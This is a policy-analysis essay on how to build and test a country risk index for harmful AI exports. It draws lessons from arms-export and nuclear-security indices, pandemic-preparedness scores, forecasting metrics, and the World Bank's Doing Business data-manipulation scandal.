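Arms exporters publish very uneven data, and data from AI exporters would probably be worse. In the 2020 edition, Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Saudi Arabia had no usable arms-export figures. The researchers assigned each an export volume of 0.85% of national income, more than twice South Korea's, and an average score for customer risk.

Robinson and colleagues describe the 0.85% as the mean plus two standard deviations. The Center for Global Development describes it as the worst score minus one standard deviation, but that can't be right because it would require a standard deviation of about 1.05 percentage points. Only two of the 36 reporting countries exported more than 0.37% of their income, so the standard deviation can't have been much above 0.4. The researchers didn't use the worst score itself because Israel's score was so much worse than the others'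 that the penalty would have been excessive.

In 2025 the rules became stricter. Wickstead and Mitchell sort countries by what data exist:

| Data available | Export volume | Customer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Government figures for each buyer | Government figures | Government figures |
| Government total only | Government total | SIPRI's data on who received the weapons |
| No government figures, but SIPRI data | Worst score | SIPRI's data on who received the weapons |
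| Nothing | Worst score for the whole indicator | Worst score for the whole indicator |

Earlier editions scaled up SIPRI's estimates to replace missing government figures, but the index stopped doing this when the gaps between SIPRI's values and national data grew too large to justify it. In the 2020 edition, Japan had the lowest arms exports relative to income, partly because its constitution restricts military activity. The change appears to move Japan into the third group, which receives the worst score for volume.

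The penalty gives governments a reason to publish, but it combines secrecy and exports in one score, so a reader can't tell whether a country with a bad score sells a lot of weapons or keeps poor records. Reporting a range of plausible values and a separate transparency score would avoid this.

The size of the penalty for reporting nothing also depends on which other countries are in the index. The Center for Global Development left Israel and Russia out of the 2025 edition because it could not meaningfully measure or compare the effects of the wars they were fighting. These two countries had the highest arms exports relative to income in 2020. On the 2020 figures, removing them would lower the worst reported score from 1.9% to 0.37%, and the penalty would fall with it. An export index should not omit its largest exporters, but if it did, a fixed penalty would at least stay the same.

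### Separate rankings and measures of scale

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, takes the idea of tiers further. NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* describes three rankings in the 2023 Nuclear Security Index, each with different questions and weights. One covers 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material. Another covers 153 countries and Taiwan, which have less or none but could serve as safe havens or transit points. The third covers 46 countries and Taiwan, where saboteurs might attack nuclear facilities. An AI index could similarly use different questions for countries that make chips, host data centres or serve as transit hubs, as long as a country could appear in more than one ranking.

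The researchers used yes-or-no questions where they could, such as whether the law requires nuclear sites to have protection against cyberattacks. Another team is more likely to reach the same scores with questions like these. The researchers can't inspect the sites, so they assume that countries with appropriate rules are more likely to have good security. They invited 49 governments to check their own preliminary scores, and 26 replied. Those that did not included the United States, France, China and Russia. Where a government neither publishes its rules nor answers questions, the researchers give it a zero or use a substitute measure, such as the sophistication of its armed forces. NTI states that the index does not directly address smuggling or proliferation, so its scores for transit countries measure support for nuclear security and general political risk, not the flow of goods.

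The Tax Justice Network's Financial Secrecy Index comes closer to combining weak rules with exposure. It multiplies the cube of a jurisdiction's secrecy score by the cube root of its share of the world's cross-border financial services, so a large financial centre can rank above a more secretive but tiny one. The choice of exponents matters as much as any choice of weights. In the earlier example, control weakness was 26% in Singapore and 69% in Nicaragua. If weakness is simply multiplied by exposure, Singapore ranks higher once it has 2.7 times Nicaragua's exposure. With the cube and cube root, it would need about 6,700 times. The simple product is easier to justify for leakage, because leakage equals the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate.

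The table compares the four indices of weapons, trade controls and nuclear security. Their publishers warn about limits, but none gives rank intervals with its scores.

| Source | Target | Formula | Weights | Stated uncertainty | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright and colleagues | Quality of trade controls | Sum of points, with deductions | 400 points each for finance and enforcement, 500 for the rest | Warning about uncertainty, four clusters | Transshipment points for Russia scored above average as a group |
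| Cato Institute | Risk of selling arms to a country | Average of six indices | Equal for each index, so unequal for the four sources of risk | No claim to predict specific outcomes | Kuwait's conflict score fell from 100 to 1 |
| Wickstead and Mitchell | Harm from a country's arms exports | Export volume relative to income × customer risk | Equal for voice, military spending and income | Categories for missing data | The same customer formula in 2020 rated Qatar as safe as Austria |
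| NTI | Security of nuclear materials and facilities | Weighted sum in three separate rankings | Based on expert advice, adjustable by users | Warning about secret rules and use of substitutes | Measures rules on paper, not security at the sites |

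## Whether country indices have predicted later events

The Peddling Peril Index's comparison with Russian procurement covered only countries that had already helped to supply Russia. A stricter test is to score every country and later check what happened in all of them, including those with good scores. Nobody can do this yet for harmful AI exports, but researchers have compared scores with outcomes for pandemics, nuclear weapons programmes, political instability and mass killings.

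### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and it ranked the United States first.

Early studies found that ratings of countries' pandemic preparedness were poor predictors of COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares the index scores with reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. It finds a correlation of 0.31, which means that countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a similar rating from the World Health Organization (WHO). The two ratings correlated with each other at 0.82, so agreement between two indices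 is weak evidence that either is predictive. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reaches a similar conclusion for the mostly rich members of the OECD.

Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the odd result largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics in the countries with high scores. Misclassification matters because well-prepared countries test more people and so record more of their COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, cite earlier research which found that the true toll was commonly 50 to 100 times the reported one where testing was weak.

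The effect of timing is easiest to see within Europe, where reporting and age vary less than they do worldwide. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that scores and death rates in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom correlated at 0.52 early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, the direction the index's builders would have expected. The virus had reached some well-prepared countries first, so a test that stopped after six months mostly measured which countries were infected early. A one-year test of an export index could be misleading for the same reason, because it would cover only the routes that smugglers happened to try first.

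Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both reporting and age in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, which don't depend on anyone diagnosing COVID-19. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had with American death rates at each age:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × people in the group)

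Suppose the American rates were 10 deaths per 1,000 people over 65 and 0.5 per 1,000 younger people. An old country with 2 million people over 65 and 8 million younger people would have 24,000 expected deaths. A young country with 0.5 million people over 65 and 9.5 million younger people would have 9,750. If both had 15,000 excess deaths, their ratios of excess to expected deaths would be 0.63 and 1.54, so the young country did much worse for its age structure.

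*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies the corrections one at a time, comparing countries with similar incomes. The table shows the paper's results beside those of Ledesma and colleagues.

| Outcome | Source | Link with a higher index score |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths after 300 days | *Pandemic preparedness improves…* | 3% more deaths per 10% on the index |
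| The same, corrected for unreported deaths | *Pandemic preparedness improves…* | 7% fewer, possibly by chance |
| The same, also corrected for age | *Pandemic preparedness improves…* | 10% fewer (95% interval 0 to 19%) |
| Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | Ledesma and colleagues | Correlation of 0.11 |
| The same, corrected for age | Ledesma and colleagues | Correlation of −0.39 |

A correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for about 15% of the variation in the mortality ratio between countries. Government effectiveness, a component of the index that measures how competently a state runs its affairs, predicted the ratio better than the full index did. Its correlation was −0.60, which accounts for 36% of the variation. Some of the items closest to pandemic response had much weaker correlations, with −0.12 for having practised response plans and −0.03 for emergency operations.

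The favourable result is also fragile. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. They argue that these estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths. That may be right, but all such estimates involve modelling where death records are missing, and a model that fills the gaps using wealth or the quality of health care builds in part of the correlation with a preparedness index. After adjusting for income, the overall score's p-value was 0.0015, above the cut-off of 0.0009 that the researchers had set because they were testing 57 measures at once. The United States came only 41st of 57 high-income countries on the mortality ratio. Researchers from NTI, one of the organisations behind the index, co-led the study, according to NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*.

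Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The correlation was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance within the advanced economies or within the emerging ones. Advanced economies score about ten points higher and had fewer excess deaths in those years, so much of the overall correlation probably reflects wealth. The index shouldn't be dismissed altogether, since splitting a small sample makes any correlation harder to detect, but it seems to work mainly as a rough measure of how rich and well run a country is.

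PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, found that higher pandemic preparedness scores predicted lower mortality in countries with land borders but not in islands. This makes sense if islands could keep the virus out, since a good hospital system matters less when few people are ill. Leakage is similar, because weak controls do little damage in a country that no smuggler tries to use.

Most of these corrections are sensible, but researchers chose them after seeing a result that looked wrong. If the first correlation had come out as expected, fewer people would have asked about age and under-reporting. Anyone building an export index needs to write down its corrections before seeing the outcomes.

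### Models of nuclear proliferation

Political scientists have used past cases to study which kinds of state seek nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) followed more than 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated each country's yearly chance of exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. Proliferation was associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) analysed starting a weapons programme and possessing weapons as separate outcomes. They found that security threats mattered for both outcomes, technical capability mattered for starting a programme, and economic capacity and domestic politics mattered for possession.

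Explaining old cases is easier than predicting new ones, because a model with enough variables can fit the past through coincidences that won't recur. To guard against this, researchers can run an out-of-sample test, in which they fit the model to some of the cases and use it to predict the rest. In 2016 Mark Bell used this kind of test on the causes of proliferation that scholars had proposed. Solingen's *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?* summarises his finding that most quantitative studies offered no strong explanation of the pattern of proliferation and could not predict cases outside their samples. *Predicting Proliferation* (Kaplow and Gartzke, 2016) also criticised the field for explaining rather than predicting, and presented a model built specifically for prediction.

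Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so even in a dataset with thousands of country-years, one unusual case can change the results. South Africa, for example, built a few bombs and then dismantled them. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that nobody is sure when some programmes began or ended. The causes of proliferation may also have changed over time, and in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow checks for this by refitting models to a moving window of years.

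A proposed cause may be important even if it predicts events poorly. Military rivalry may well push states towards nuclear weapons, even though most rivals never build them. Likewise, shell companies could contribute to chip smuggling but poorly predict which country smugglers will use next year.

### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

Later events can show that an index's probabilities are too high or too low, but a ranking can't be tested this way because it doesn't give the likelihood of an event. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026* (2025) gives each country's chance of any electoral violence, of severe violence and of moderate violence. Its index score is the average of the first two. Venezuela has a 97% chance of any violence and an 86% chance of severe violence, so its score is 91. Randahl, Leis and Gåsste (2025) explain in *Electoral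 Vulnerability Index 2025* how they use machine learning to produce the forecasts from V-Dem's ratings, data on digital politics and World Bank statistics.

Discrimination is a forecast's ability to rank countries that will have an event above those that won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the forecast ranked a randomly chosen country that had the event above a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can be computed for any index because it depends only on the order of the countries.

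Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the probabilities imply. For the 14 countries at the top of the Kofi Annan Foundation's list, the chances of severe violence add up to about 6.5. If severe violence occurs in six or seven of them, the forecasts look well calibrated on average. If it occurs in two, they were probably too high. A forecast can do well on AUC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated forecast would leave the AUC the same but make the probabilities too low. Giving every country the average risk would be calibrated overall but wouldn't help anyone choose between countries.

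The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast of severe violence in Bangladesh scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the violence happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't.

As *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) notes, the Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is

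p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. An index builder therefore gains nothing by exaggerating a risk to attract attention or by playing it down to avoid a diplomatic complaint.

### False alarms when events are rare

Suppose that five of 200 states are each the source of a harmful transfer in a given year. An index flags the 20 highest-scoring states, including four of those five.

| | Harmful transfer | No harmful transfer | Total |
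|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 179 | 180 |
| Total | 5 | 195 | 200 |

The index has done well, identifying 80% of the events by flagging 10% of the states. The flags alone give an AUC of 0.86. Yet 16 of the 20 flagged states (80%) had no harmful transfer. If a flag counts as a prediction of a harmful transfer, the index was right about 183 of the 200 states (91.5%). Flagging no states would have been right about 195 (97.5%), so overall accuracy is not a useful measure here.

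Brier scores show the same thing. Giving every state the average risk of 2.5% scores 0.0244. Giving the flagged states 20% and the others 0.6% scores 0.0210, an improvement of 14%. Giving the flagged states 100% and the others 0% scores 0.085, more than three times as bad as using the average risk. The average risk is a fairer benchmark for rare events than a guess of 50% for every state, which scores 0.25 and is easy to beat.

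Whether 16 false alarms are too many depends on what is done about flagged countries. At a 20% risk, a measure that would prevent the transfer is worth taking if the harm from the transfer is more than five times the burden of the measure. Extra checks on end users could easily meet that standard. Refusing to sell advanced chips to all 20 flagged countries might not, and the 16 governments with no harmful transfer would have good reason to complain.

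### The record of instability and mass-killing forecasts

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a model built for a CIA-funded task force. The model uses only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. The researchers compared 117 onsets of civil war, democratic collapse and similar crises with stable countries from the same region and year. Using data from two years before each onset, the model correctly classified about 80% of onsets and 82% of stable cases.

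At those rates, most alarms in a normal year would be false, because instability began in only 1.9% of country-years. If it began in three of 160 countries, a model with an 80% success rate would flag an average of 2.4 of them. An 18% error rate would add about 28 false alarms among the other 157 countries, so only about one alarm in 13 would be right. This estimate is rough because Goldstone and colleagues chose controls that had been stable for several years.

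They also tested the model on the years from 1995 to 2004. For each year they estimated the weights from earlier data only and ranked all the countries, as an analyst could have done at the time, then checked where the next onsets fell in the ranking. But Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked in that same decade and has been fairly poor since. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies that the model rated as stable, explain only part of the decline. A model that passes one out-of-sample test may therefore still predict poorly in later years, so an export index would need testing again whenever technology or smuggling routes change.

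Mass killings are rarer still. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) covers 168 countries, and a new mass killing begins in about two of them each year. The project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. In its out-of-sample tests, about two thirds of new mass killings began in countries that the model had ranked in the top 30. Picking 30 countries at random would identify 18% of them, so the model is useful, but in a typical year nearly 29 of the top 30 have no new mass killing.

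The calibration of the Early Warning Project's model is harder to judge. The project reports that 1.4% of countries see a new mass killing each year and that the model's average two-year risk is 1.6%, and it treats the two figures as similar. But a yearly rate of 1.4% is about 2.8% over two years, which would mean 4.7 onsets among 168 countries, compared with 2.7 at the model's average risk. The lower estimate could still be right if mass killing has become less common.

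Such forecasts can go wrong because of small changes to the model or delays in recording events. Minor adjustments to the model moved South Sudan from 86th to 18th in a year, although its data had hardly changed. Burkina Faso rose from 29th to 6th, mainly because the researchers had only just recorded a mass killing that began in 2019 and left more than 1,000 people dead. Anyone who checked the 2019 forecasts before then would have counted Burkina Faso as a country with no new mass killing. Since researchers took five years to record a killing of this size, they may take at least as long to record a shipment of servers.

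The Early Warning Project's forecasters wrote in The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) that mass killings were too rare to grade their performance with much confidence. The three countries with recent onsets of state-led killing at the time (Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan) had all been among those the models rated most at risk. The project now has a longer record. Its latest ranking, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, covers 2025–26 and puts Myanmar first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* gives India's estimated risk as 7.5% by the end of 2026. The absence of a new mass killing in India by then would hardly count against the forecast, which gives that outcome a 92.5% chance.

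V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will drop a category within two years, for example from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. In test forecasts for the 2010s it had an AUC of 0.85. V-Dem also publishes the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged countries that go on to have the event, averaged over different cut-offs for flagging. The model scored 0.45 on this measure, compared with 0.04 for a guess based on the average risk. This measure is more informative than AUC for rare events because it falls when false alarms far outnumber correct warnings.

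The V-Dem test was probably easier than real forecasting. V-Dem's ratings supply many of the inputs and also determine each country's category, so a country just above a boundary is easy to flag. The test also used a later version of the data, in which experts could have revised their ratings after seeing what happened. The Early Warning Project tries to avoid this by choosing variables that are unlikely to have been coded with hindsight.

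### Composites and fitted models

A composite index uses weights chosen by judgement, while a fitted model uses weights estimated from past events. With thousands of events, the fitted model would usually predict better, but with only a handful, its weights depend heavily on chance. Suppose 40 of 200 states have large free-trade zones, and three of a year's five diversions go through those 40. The risk is then 7.5% for states with a zone and 1.25% for states without one, so states with zones look six times as risky. If one of the three shipments had gone through a state without a zone, the ratio would be about 2.7.

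A rough rule in statistics is to have at least ten events for every weight a model estimates. A model with ten indicators would need 100 events. At five events a year, that would take two decades, and by then the early events would involve chips and routes that no longer matter. Modellers can shrink the weights towards zero to limit the effect of chance, as the Early Warning Project does, but South Sudan still moved 68 places in the project's ranking.

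Fitted models also reproduce biases in the outcome data. A model trained on reported COVID-19 deaths in early 2020 could have treated preparedness as a risk factor, and one trained on recorded chip-smuggling cases might treat active prosecution the same way. A composite index can also suffer from detection bias, but its builder can at least choose not to count good enforcement as a risk.

A third difficulty is explaining the results to the countries they rank. Venezuela ranks only 81st for risk of mass killing, mainly because it is in the Americas, where such killings have been less common. Region is a legitimate predictor, but a government that lost access to chips because of its neighbours' record would have good reason to object. The Early Warning Project also warns that its variables aren't necessarily causes, so changing them might not lower the risk.

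For AI exports, the best option is probably a composite with a very small fitted model on top. The builder would combine supply capacity, exposure and control weakness by a formula that follows from how leakage happens, and then use past events to estimate only two numbers, a and b, in

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

where p is the probability of a harmful transfer. If a were −5.5 and b were 0.05, a score of 20 would mean a risk of 1.1% and a score of 80 a risk of 18%. An estimate of b near zero would be a sign that the score tells users nothing about the recorded events. Two numbers still need a couple of dozen events, but that is a few years of data instead of twenty.

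### A test for an AI export index

The builder should finalise the scores before the test period begins. The VIEWS competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict is a good model. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), entrants had to submit their forecasts by the end of June 2024, and the organisers store them securely until the outcomes are known. The publisher of an export index could deposit its scores and probabilities for transfers in 2028 and 2029, along with its code and input data, with an outside body at the end of 2027. The date matters because official data arrive late. The Early Warning Project published its forecasts for 2024–25 in December 2024, when half of the period was already over.

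Leakage and deliberate export need separate tests. For leakage, the event to predict could be the diversion of chips equivalent to at least 760 H100s through a country, which is close to the American threshold for significant remote computing. For deliberate export, it could be a licensed sale of spyware or surveillance tools to a government that independent investigators later find abusing them. In both cases, the index's builder should decide in advance what evidence is enough to show that the event happened, such as a conviction or two independent sets of shipping documents.

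A test of an index needs outcomes that were not also used to compute the scores. If the exposure component uses foreign prosecutions, the test could use shipments that researchers trace in trade documents. Past cases are a fair predictor of future ones, but graders need to date each case by when the goods shipped. Otherwise an indictment in 2028 for a shipment in 2025 would count as a successful forecast, even though the builder may have known about the shipment when scoring the country.

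Uneven detection can make a worthless index look good. Suppose an index flags 30 states, and investigators find six diversions there and six in the other 170. The recorded rates are 20% and 3.5%, so the flagged states look 5.7 times as risky. If investigators detect half of the diversions in flagged states but only a tenth elsewhere, the true numbers are 12 and 60, and the rates are 40% and 35%. Nearly all of the apparent difference in risk then comes from uneven detection. Since nobody knows the real detection rates, the builder should publish how much better detection would have to be in the flagged states for them to be no riskier than the rest, which in this example is 5.7 times. Graders should also repeat the test with several sources of outcomes, because the COVID-19 result depended on whose estimates of excess deaths the researchers used.

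Publishing a ranking could make detection more uneven, since investigators may look harder at countries with bad scores and then find more cases there. To check for this, the builder could withhold the scores of a few randomly chosen countries until the test is over, then compare the number of cases investigators find there with the number in countries with similar published scores.

The index should also have to predict events better than simpler rules do. The two-number formula can give each rule its own probabilities, so that the Brier scores are comparable.

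| Simple rule | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Supply capacity alone | Exposure and control weakness add useful information |
| Recorded cases in the previous two years | The index does more than repeat known offenders |
| Government effectiveness alone | Measures specific to AI exports are worth collecting |
| The American list of five diversion-risk countries | The calculation improves on officials' judgement |

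Supply capacity may be the hardest single predictor of leakage for an index to outperform, since large chip markets have more chips to steal. If the full index doesn't predict leakage better than chip counts do, the builder should publish the counts instead, because they don't require choosing weights.

Results from one test period will be very uncertain. If the index catches four of five events, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 28% to over 99%. If the capacity rule catches three, the two differ by only one event. With 40 catches out of 50, the interval narrows to between 66% and 90%, but at five events a year that takes a decade. A lower threshold would produce more events, but graders would need to count a network's repeated shipments through one country as a single case. The builder could publish a first grade in 2030 and a revised one in 2034, after slower investigations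 have finished, and keep all old scores so that results can be combined across editions.

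## How governments respond to rankings, and how some manipulate them

Publishing an export index would change the behaviour it measures, because governments would want better scores and some would try to get them without reducing the risk. The best-studied example is Doing Business, the World Bank index that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. It prompted governments worldwide to change their laws, and the Bank abandoned it in 2021 after finding that its staff had altered data.

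### Evidence that rankings change behaviour

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons attribute the power of rankings to social pressure. A ranking lets voters, investors and rival governments see how a country compares with others, and officials act to protect their reputation with these groups. In 2015 Kelley and Simmons reported that countries were more likely to criminalise human trafficking once the US State Department included them in its annual report on the subject.

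Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested the theory on Doing Business. The World Bank put its data online from 2002 but first ranked all countries in 2006. The researchers compared 134 countries before and after the ranking began on four measures of how hard it is to start a business, controlling for factors such as national income, democracy and World Bank loans. The percentages below are approximate conversions of their estimates.

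| Measure | Change after 2006 | Change beyond the existing trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −10% | None |
| Cost | −11% | −5% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Days needed | −8% | −3%, possibly by chance |

These are first-year effects. Each year's figure in the model depends on the previous year's, so the eventual reductions beyond the trend would be about 15% for cost and 9% for procedures. Neither estimate quite reaches statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The Bank also ranked every country at once, which left no unranked group for comparison, so something else that happened around 2006 could explain the change. But the Bank had already published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and if governments reacted to those lists, the comparison understates the effect.

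By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that, on average, these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places between 2007 and 2014, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Each reform raised countries with committees by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 elsewhere. The committees may have picked the reforms that counted most, carried them out better, or reported them more carefully. But governments keen on reform are also more likely to set up a committee, and some committees may have started after the reforms, since their exact start dates aren't known.

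An experiment with 150 American investment professionals gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. All saw the same four figures for an unnamed emerging economy: 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and income of $6,000 per person. One group saw nothing else, a second also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third learned that it ranked 130th. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

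The group that saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher than the group that saw 130. Investors who saw no rank gave ratings 0.98 points higher than the 130 group and 0.15 points lower than the 30 group, though the 0.15-point difference could be due to chance. A bad rank therefore lowered ratings much more than a good rank raised them. However, the penalty for a bad rank shrinks to 0.59 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the investors' backgrounds. Real investors also know much more about a country than five numbers. If chip suppliers react in a similar way, an export index would matter most to the countries with the worst scores, which would then have the strongest motive to cheat.

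Politicians behave as if ranks matter. Doshi and colleagues found 51 news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed Doing Business, and officials from half of those countries had committed to a target rank. In India, Narendra Modi promised to lift the country from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His government drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the index's components, and cut the official time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also created a ranking of India's own states, and in one edition Modi's party governed seven of the top ten. The party's states may have cooperated more, or the government may have used the ranking to reward its allies.

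### Real reform and better scores

A government can improve its score without making life easier for companies. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2011) compared the rules recorded in the World Bank's Doing Business with surveys of firms and found that the two often differed. Some firms in countries that ranked badly for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked well. The New Times' *World Bank's Doing Business report was influential albeit with flaws* describes how Annette Brown worked on American aid projects that aimed to cut the number of days needed to register a business, whatever the real barriers were. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group accepts that rankings strongly motivate governments, but advises the Bank not to make such indicators explicit targets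 of its projects.

Neither the regressions nor the committee data show how much of the reform was real, and Doshi and colleagues leave that question open. The builder of an export index could get some idea of whether a reform is real by looking at things that earn no points. Suppose a country gets points for the number of checks it makes on buyers of AI servers. It raises the number from 50 to 500 a year, but cuts the average check from two working days to one hour. Its score improves even though inspectors now spend about 63 days a year on these checks instead of 100. Checks on machine tools, which don't affect the score, might also drop because the same staff do both. A fall in the number of diverted servers that foreign investigators find would be better evidence of reform, provided they kept looking as hard as before.

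### How World Bank staff changed the data

In June 2020, World Bank employees reported irregularities in two editions of Doing Business, and the Bank then paused the next one. After internal reviews identified the altered data, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the firm's findings from about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

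The first case concerned China, which ranked 78th in the 2017 edition and had complained repeatedly that the index did not reflect its reforms. In October 2017, the draft of the next edition ranked it 85th. Its score had improved, but the countries ranked near it had improved more. At the time, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member states, including China.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's score with data from Hong Kong, which was ranked separately at 5th. That would have put China 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected the idea for political reasons and asked staff to use only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two. Staff found that this would also raise China's competitors. They then looked for individual data points they could justify changing and altered three,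 on starting a business, legal rights and taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so either score was defensible. No other score changed because no other country had a similar law. An auditor who examined only this item might well have approved it. The change was improper because staff had seen the ranking first and then looked for data that would improve China's place in it.

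The draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index and by then a director in the Bank's research department, told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the estimated time needed to comply with its new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, but its rank stayed the same.

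Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the people who supplied the data. An internal check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but Djankov had three of them left out, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and took it off the list of most improved countries. Djankov also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

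Those named dispute much of this account:

- **Kim** said that aides may have mistaken a wish to be informed about China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered the changes.
- **Georgieva** denied asking Djankov to work on the 2018 edition, and rejected the findings about her role after they came out. She was by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose board reviewed the evidence in October 2021 and said that it did not conclusively show improper conduct.
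- **Djankov** denied any role in the 2018 edition, though the investigators found emails that contradicted this. Djankov defended the decision on Azerbaijan as correct and said that two senior Bank officials for the Middle East had prompted the Saudi change. Both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place.

Machen and colleagues also say that their findings do not imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials. The affair is evidence that an index's publisher may change data to please a government, but it does not prove that any government asked for false data.

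Several weaknesses made the changes easier. Staff, especially those on short contracts, feared losing their jobs, and many of the rules they thought Djankov had broken were unwritten. The Bank also sold advice to the governments it ranked. Saudi Arabia had bought a lot of this advice, some of it on subjects the index scored, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would bring large gains in the ranking.

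The World Bank published the findings on 16 September 2021 in its *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* and discontinued the Doing Business index. Paul Romer, the Bank's former chief economist, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events justified his earlier concern about how easy the rankings were to manipulate.

### The safeguards in Business Ready

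The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024 and 101 in its second, which came out in December 2025. A third edition, on 164 economies, is due by the end of 2026.

The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) gives each economy separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. It draws on questionnaires answered by nearly 5,000 experts and surveys of 58,000 firms, or about 570 per economy. A government can rewrite a law in a month, but it would struggle to influence the answers of hundreds of randomly chosen companies. The surveys take place only every three years, so a real improvement may take that long to show. They also don't cover how hard it is to start a business, because few established firms have recent experience of it. That topic still depends on experts alone, and it is one of the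 three on which staff changed China's data.

The Bank now publishes detailed data and the tools to repeat its calculations. This lets outsiders find errors in the arithmetic, but it would not have exposed the changes to China's data, because anyone who recalculated the ranking from the altered tables would also have put China 78th. A dated public log of every change to the data would have been more useful, especially if it also recorded who had seen the draft ranks before each change.

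Governments can help validate the data by answering questionnaires, and they can discuss it in meetings. The World Bank says these meetings take place "without modifying data" and publishes a schedule of them. It still allows high-level contact at its annual meetings, where a senior Chinese official brought up China's score in 2017.

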